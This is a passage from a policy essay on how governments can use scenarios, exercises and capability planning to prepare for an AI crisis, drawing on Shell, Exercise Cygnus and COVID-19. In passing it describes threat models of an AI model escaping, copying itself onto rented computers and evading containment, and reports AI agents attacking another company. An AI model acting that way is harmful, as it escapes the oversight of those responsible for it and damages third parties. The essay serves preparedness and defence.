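Organisers can ask each player for a private recommendation before the discussion and again after the second turn. If hardly anyone changes their recommendation, either the new information was irrelevant to the decision or the players were not prepared to reconsider. To help tell these apart, organisers can ask Alexander's question about what evidence would change someone's mind. Players can also swap roles, so that someone who usually argues for faster development has to defend the safety agency's position.

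Giving players a limited budget also helps. Robot Insurgency lists seven capabilities and five plans that players wanted. With money for only three, they would have had to decide whether a channel to China mattered more than backup systems for food and finance. Smith and colleagues propose giving future groups one of the missing capabilities, such as rapid tracing of an attack, to see whether it helps them. The result would be stronger evidence of the capability's value than a request for it, because people in a crisis often ask for information that would not change their decision.

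Including new kinds of participants in an exercise may bring new options. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to study what business and civil society could do. Their suggestions include safety conditions in contracts and insurance, and plans by employers and unions to retrain workers. A group of only security officials might never think of these options because its members don't insure data centres or run unions.

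### When nobody acts on the findings

An exercise can identify a serious gap that then goes unfixed, as happened after Britain's pandemic exercises before 2020. Participants return to their normal work, and the report goes to people who did not take part. RAND can publish its lists of missing abilities, but it has no authority to make a ministry pay for them.

Before a government runs its own exercise, it can name an official with the authority to assign work and set aside some money to fix the problems the exercise reveals. Each finding then needs a person responsible for the fix, a deadline and a test of whether it worked. For example, the government could write "By 1 March, the regulator will have the night number of every company with a large data centre, and will ring each one without warning" rather than "Improve coordination with industry", which gives nobody a specific task.

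The government should then run the difficult part of the exercise again. If the minister's lawyer found that the law did not apply abroad, officials might arrange for a neighbouring state to act on request. The second exercise could start when the company finds its model abroad, and include a new lawyer and someone from the neighbouring state. The participants might discover that the neighbouring state needs a court order, which takes three days to get.

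Organisers can judge whether an exercise was worth running by answering these questions a few months later:

1. Did players have to make a decision that they, or someone they advise, might really face?
2. Did choosing one option mean giving up another?
3. Did the new information break an assumption in the plan?
4. Did the exercise reveal a gap that was not on a list of expected findings the organisers had written beforehand?
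5. Could someone who was not there check the gap in law, staffing or equipment?
6. Has anyone closed the gap and tested the repair?

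## Whether the methods work and carry over to AI

A few months after an exercise, organisers can check whether anyone closed the gaps it revealed, but they can't easily tell whether the government would now cope better with a real crisis, because crises are rare and nobody can rerun one without the planning. Researchers have therefore tested narrower claims, mostly about how scenarios affect people's beliefs and choices.

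### Confidence and probability

In 1993 Schoemaker, who had helped describe Shell's method as a series of steps, published experiments on how scenarios affect confidence. MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. But the study had no control group, and reconsidering their forecasts might have been enough to make the students less sure.

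Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use the conjunction fallacy to counter overconfidence. People commit this fallacy when they judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of the events in it, which is impossible. They often make this mistake, so a detailed scenario can make surprising outcomes feel possible to someone who is too sure of a forecast.

A 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew their subject better.

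The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported a more damaging result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must if exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary, *Mind Wide Open*.

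Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but would not remove the distortion. For example, an expert might give 80% to Canada staying together, 15% to Quebec leaving and 5% to a wider break-up before the exercise, then 70%, 50% and 38% after it. Scaled down, the later figures become 44%, 32% and 24%, so the chance of some kind of break-up still rises from 20% to 56%.

Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Specialists who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, the type who usually forecast best, were affected most. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the faulty arithmetic, because an event that did not happen may still have been fairly likely. For example, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%.

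Planners who want probabilities should therefore collect them before rather than after a scenario workshop. For AI, they should trust probabilities collected at either time less than usual. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack background data or feedback on earlier judgements, and experts judging a capability jump have neither.

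### Choices

Someone shows framing bias if they approve a plan when told that it protects 60 of 100 power stations but reject it when told that it leaves 40 exposed. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

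In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, participants played a business simulation in which they had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Imagining several futures helped them switch, mainly by strengthening their belief in the new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. A government would need to make a similar switch after a capability jump, but unlike the players, it would also have to persuade voters and staff.

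Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students, at three workshops where American transport agencies were choosing investments for the next 30 years. A few days before each workshop, the experts recommended for or against projects such as highways and rail lines. Each expert then read one scenario and spent the morning judging how the projects would do in it, working with others who had read the same scenario. In the afternoon, they heard how the projects had fared in the other scenarios.

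At the workshop for an ocean port, experts changed about 70% of their judgements in some way after seeing all the scenarios. Average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certain, because some experts became surer and others less sure.

The morning session had a more predictable effect. When experts changed their minds about a project, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their assigned scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful there. A ministry whose staff read only *AI 2027* can therefore expect them to shift towards plans that suit that scenario. Experts who had been certain from the start changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the whole group.

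The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from a commitment to specific projects to a general fund. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%.

This is the most encouraging result for planners who face deep uncertainty, but the study had no control group because the agency needed real advice from everyone. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people.

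### Foresight and profit

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, assessed in 2008 how much each company needed to study its future and how well it did so, then looked at the companies' results in 2015. Schrøder (2018), in the Aarhus University article *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, reports that the study followed 70 large European companies and that the well-prepared ones were 33% more profitable than average. Slides by Rohrbeck (2018) show a profitability of 16% for these companies, compared with 12% on average. Their market value also grew by 75%, three times the average.

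The profits made in 2015 can't have paid for the planning in 2008, but good management could have produced both. Suppose well-run companies earn 18%, badly run ones earn 8%, and foresight has no effect. If 80% of the prepared companies are well run, compared with 40% of all companies, the prepared ones will earn 16% on average and the whole group 12%, the same figures as on Rohrbeck's slide.

The prepared group was also small. Schrøder reports that about one company in five prepared strategically, which would be 14 of the 70, so two or three very successful companies could have raised the average considerably. Companies that failed or were taken over before 2015 may be missing from the sample. To show causation, researchers would have to randomly assign companies to use scenario planning or go without it for years, which few boards would accept.

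### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known evidence for scenario planning is Wack's account of his work at Shell, published in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. By 1972, his team had concluded that the main oil-exporting countries would soon have good reason to hold back production, because their reserves were limited and some already earned more than they could spend. The team then showed Shell's managers that cheap, plentiful oil could continue only if several very unlikely things happened together. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack argued that Shell's managers understood what was happening sooner than their competitors did.

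Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of America's thousand largest companies reported using scenarios by 1981. Some of those roughly 380 companies would have had striking successes even if the method did nothing, and people rarely retell the failures.

Wack himself gave a more modest account of the scenarios' influence than the popular one, estimating that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on them before the shock. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, later argued that much of the published history of the company's 1970s scenarios was misleading. Shell was also not the only source of warnings, as James Akins, an American diplomat, had published one in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

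Measuring what the scenarios achieved would require comparing Shell's investments in 1972 and 1973 with those of rivals that had read the same public warnings. Without that comparison, the case suggests only that managers who had already thought through a shortage may have recognised one faster. Faster recognition would help somewhat in a capability jump, but a government would still lack any inspectors or generators it had failed to arrange.

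### Britain's influenza plans and COVID-19

British pandemic planning offers better evidence because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry investigated it in detail, with legal powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. The inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, so officials concentrated on treating the sick, managing deaths and keeping services running. They gave little thought to preventing infection on a national scale.

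The British government also rehearsed for a severe influenza pandemic. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise that began in the seventh week of a simulated outbreak. It showed that Britain's plans and resources could not cope, particularly in social care, and it produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 officials had completed work on only eight of them, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

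A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, used the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. Participants discussed quarantine, protective equipment and contact tracing. Officials had therefore considered a disease much closer to COVID-19 than influenza is, but this had little effect on the main strategy.

Some of the preparation for influenza still helped in 2020.

| Prepared for influenza | Use against COVID-19 |
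|---|---|
| Draft emergency legislation, written after Cygnus | The basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020 |
| A stockpile of protective equipment | Useful, but it ran short and lacked some items, such as enough gowns |
| Antiviral drugs | None, because they work only against influenza |
| An advance contract for influenza vaccine | None, because COVID-19 needed a new vaccine |
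| A plan to manage the effects of the virus | Of limited use once ministers decided to suppress it |

The legislation carried over because ministers need emergency powers in almost any pandemic, whereas the drugs' usefulness depended on the type of virus. A government preparing for AI can likewise sort its measures by how much they depend on the particular threat. A law that lets officials inspect a developer would help in many kinds of crisis, but a filter that blocks one method of attack may be useless against the next model.

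The Inquiry also criticised planners for relying on a single reasonable worst case and recommended a wider range of scenarios. This supports scenario planning, but it doesn't show that Britain would have done better with it. Planners already had a second scenario from Alice, but no one had the authority and money to act on it.

Assessments of preparedness can also be badly wrong. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an expert comparison of 195 countries, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19. The ratings in the pilot study of AI crisis preparedness described earlier depend on the same kind of judgement, and there is even less experience to base them on.

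### The British AI scenarios after three years

In 2023, British officials wrote five scenarios for the world in 2030, so nobody can fully assess them yet. By late 2026, each resembled events in some respects but not in others. The scenario descriptions in this table come from the Government Office for Science, and the comparison with events is a rough judgement.

| Scenario | What fits by late 2026 | What does not |
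|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable systems have caused accidents | The strongest models are not open source |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A few technology companies control the leading systems | Those systems are general, where the scenario has narrow ones |
| AI "Wild West" | Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download | A few companies still dominate the frontier |
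| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | General systems are becoming too capable to evaluate fully | Strong open models exist as well |
| AI Disappoints | People and organisations adopt AI unevenly | AI capability and investment have risen sharply |

The office had said that the real future would mix elements of all five scenarios. That is sensible, but almost any outcome would then fit, so a good match is poor evidence of foresight. A contradiction is more informative. In the AI Disappoints scenario, AI improves more slowly than expected and investors look elsewhere. According to the office's 2026 update, spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and weekly ChatGPT users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Progress could still slow, but from a much higher level than the scenario assumed.

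In 2026 the Government Office for Science reviewed its list of uncertainties, judged that they were still the right ones and made only small changes, but it completely rewrote the evidence behind them. The office did not publish the 2023 scenarios until April 2025, by which time a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had already released a strong model trained at a fraction of the cost of Western ones. A planning team can probably keep its list of uncertainties for several years, but it should expect to replace the evidence every year.

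Departments have used the scenarios widely, and the office reports regular demand for them, but neither fact shows that the scenarios helped. To establish that, a department would have to name a decision it changed because of a scenario, and then show that the change helped.

The office also tested the 2023 scenarios on members of the public, in a smaller and quicker exercise than it would have liked. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. If vivid outcomes seem more likely, as Tetlock's experiment suggests, a set of mostly troubled futures may leave readers too pessimistic.

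### *AI 2027* so far

*AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can check it more strictly. The crisis over the leaked memo comes about 30 months after the story's publication in April 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the story's speed. At that rate, the equivalent moment would come after 33 to 43 months, between January and November 2028. But the ratio is unlikely to stay constant because the story accelerates, and the AI Futures Project was assessing its own forecast.

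The story was close to right on one important measure. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve twice as fast by late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's overall progress had nearly doubled in speed, which Cotra's reasoning suggests would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If she is right, Anthropic was on the story's timetable or slightly ahead of it, though this comparison uses only one company's data.

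The details matched less well. In the story one company has a clear lead, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to the frontier. The story's safety team warns in January 2027 that a model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenAI's agents had probably attacked another company by July 2026, though that is different from running independently on stolen computers. A ministry that used the story's dates to schedule its safety work would have been six months late for that kind of incident.

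Even if *AI 2027* proved right in every detail, it would have helped a government only if officials changed a plan after reading it.

### What was ready in April and July 2026

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a fair test of readiness because it followed a period of unusually fast progress. Governments had made some general preparations. Several had institutes that test advanced models, and the United States had announced in July 2025 that it would update its incident response plans. California had required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026.

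Those preparations fell well short of a plan for a capability jump. In Britain, the Government Office for Science had not yet finished its new scenarios, which came out in June. The national risk register treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like an ageing population, so AI was not among the acute emergencies for which departments must keep a response ready. The government assessed 23 of its response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time had people try to find faults in the assessment. But in August Mengesha and colleagues still found no named body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. Governments may have secret plans, but other agencies, hospitals and power companies can't rehearse them.

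The attack on Hugging Face in July tested OpenAI, a company rather than a government. Within weeks, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the Astra work that did not meet them, much faster than Britain dealt with the lessons of Cygnus. A company can halt its own work without a new law, and OpenAI had just seen its systems harm somebody else. But it was responding to an actual attack, not a scenario. OpenAI also decided for itself how strict the controls should be and when the paused work could resume.

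Laws that require reports do not fill this gap by themselves, because a regulator may receive a report and have no power to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws depend on someone in government being able to trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage.

### Can planners list the futures that matter?

Applying these methods to AI relies on up to four assumptions: planners can list the relevant futures, the same responses help in many of them, a warning arrives in time, and institutions act on it. COVID-19 tested all four, and each held only in part.

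The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a strong reason to doubt that planners can list the possible futures. He argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems with complicated interactions and no slack, because nobody can foresee how separate failures will combine. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, which act too fast for people to intervene easily and which companies are adding to systems that were already complex.

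Mengesha and colleagues' partial answer is that planners can learn what a response requires without listing every cause. For a model that copies itself onto rented computers, planners need to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown. The answers are much the same whether the model escaped through a software flaw, a careless employee or a thief.

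The answer works only for consequences that someone has thought of. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of threats and questions limits what they can find. Lists also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues note that America's planning scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape official lists of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

Jackson's alternative is resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. He argues that it can even be a competitive advantage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI now and gains £100bn a year but loses £50bn of that to accidents and misuse. Another country adopts it three years later, gains the same amount and loses only £20bn. The careful country's total benefit overtakes the other's after eight years:

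50t = 80(t − 3), so t = 8

These figures are invented, and Jackson's futures are also hypothetical. He assumes that the benefits are large and that accidents fall short of a national catastrophe. Resilience is a weaker answer if one accident could be too large to recover from.

If planners can't list the possible futures, Robust Decision Making and morphological analysis can still find weaknesses in a plan, but neither can support the claim that the plan is robust. Assumption-Based Planning is less affected because it starts from what the plan takes for granted. Capability-based planning is still useful where it builds general abilities, such as backup power or staff who can move between crises. Exercises are also still useful, as long as nobody treats the script as the limit of what could happen.

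### Do the same responses help in many futures?

Two British studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, coordination ranked first under most rules. The Government Office for Science had earlier named three areas for low-regret action in its 2023 scenarios: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and strengthening international collaboration. The influenza plans are consistent with these findings, since the part that carried over was a general legal power.

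Widely useful measures may not be the ones that end a crisis. A government could coordinate well and still fail because it can't contain a rogue AI system. In the worst cases in the pilot, nearly every capability the team had rated was indispensable, so having only those that are also useful in milder crises would help little. Some measures that look useful everywhere may also be unavailable. For example, every government would benefit from international collaboration on AI, but it is hard to get because of the same rivalry that makes it valuable.

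The pilot suggests that the specialised part of the list may be short. When the team took the capabilities needed in threats to human survival and removed those also needed in global catastrophes, only one family remained: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government could therefore build coordination for the many crises in which it helps, and prepare containment separately for the worst ones. The specialised part might grow, though, when someone rates the other 52 capabilities.

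If responses to different scenarios overlap very little, searching for a robust strategy is mostly wasted effort, and so is ranking capabilities by how many scenarios they help in. Planners would have to pick a few futures and prepare for each one separately. Backcasting would suit that work because it starts from one goal. Planners would also need probabilities to decide which futures to spend money on, a judgement that most of these methods are designed to postpone.

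### Will a warning arrive in time?

Britain had about 12 weeks between China's first report of a cluster of pneumonia cases, at the end of December 2019, and the national lockdown on 23 March 2020. That was enough time to turn a draft into law but not to build mass testing from a small base, so whether a warning comes early enough depends on what the government still has to do when it arrives.

Outsiders may get no warning of a jump in AI capabilities, because a developer can keep a much stronger model to itself for months. Any doctor may notice a pandemic as it spreads through the public, but few independent people would see a capability jump inside a company.

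Still, there was some warning of the events of 2026. Some developers' own alerts had gone off in 2025, and Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data. Governments could require that kind of access. They could also shorten their own lead times, which has the same effect as an earlier warning and doesn't depend on a developer's honesty.

Neither remedy helps against a jump that takes days. Mengesha and colleagues judged that a competent government could generally improvise only one of their 13 capabilities in time. A government without a warning would therefore have to rely on that one and whatever it had already built.

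Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways and staged preparation depend on this premise and would fail if it were false. Assumption-Based Planning would still work if planners immediately started the hedges that take a long time. Capability-based planning works for abilities that are ready before the crisis, and a no-notice exercise can test whether they are. A scenario workshop can also help officials recognise an event they didn't foresee sooner, though the Shell story supports no more than that.

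### Will institutions act?

Cygnus is the main evidence against this premise. Britain identified the problem, wrote it down and had more than three years to fix it. Wack found much the same at Shell, where most decision centres had heard the scenarios and carried on as before. In Phadnis and colleagues' workshops, the most certain people changed their minds least, and senior officials are often certain. Warnings about a crisis that may never happen also have to compete with current problems for attention.

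Institutions act when a danger is already present. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in days, and OpenAI stopped some of its work within weeks of discovering the attack. In 1976 the American government acted too early on swine flu. So the difficulty is getting people to spend money and effort while the event is still hypothetical.

To remedy this, the Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of each exercise and a plan of action within six. Publishing the findings makes it embarrassing for a government to neglect them. The government faced no such embarrassment at the time over Cygnus, because it kept the report private until 2020. Governments could apply the same rule to AI exercises, putting details that would help an attacker in a classified annex. However, the rule sets no deadline for carrying out the plan,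 so a minister can publish a good plan and leave it unfunded.

Governments and companies also tend to wait for a crisis before building the networks they need to handle it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, that found this pattern in the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. The networks did eventually form in all three cases, but a fast-moving AI incident may not leave people time to find the right contacts.

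If institutions won't act on warnings, scenarios, signposts and exercises are worth little, because they all produce advice that someone must still act on. Measures that need no further decision remain useful, such as a generator that starts when the grid fails, a legal duty that takes effect at a stated threshold, or a contract that already obliges a supplier to deliver. Jackson adds that companies, local governments and infrastructure operators can strengthen themselves without waiting for national policy. A hospital can use Assumption-Based Planning to ask what would happen if its suppliers' software failed for a week, then buy what it needs from its own budget.
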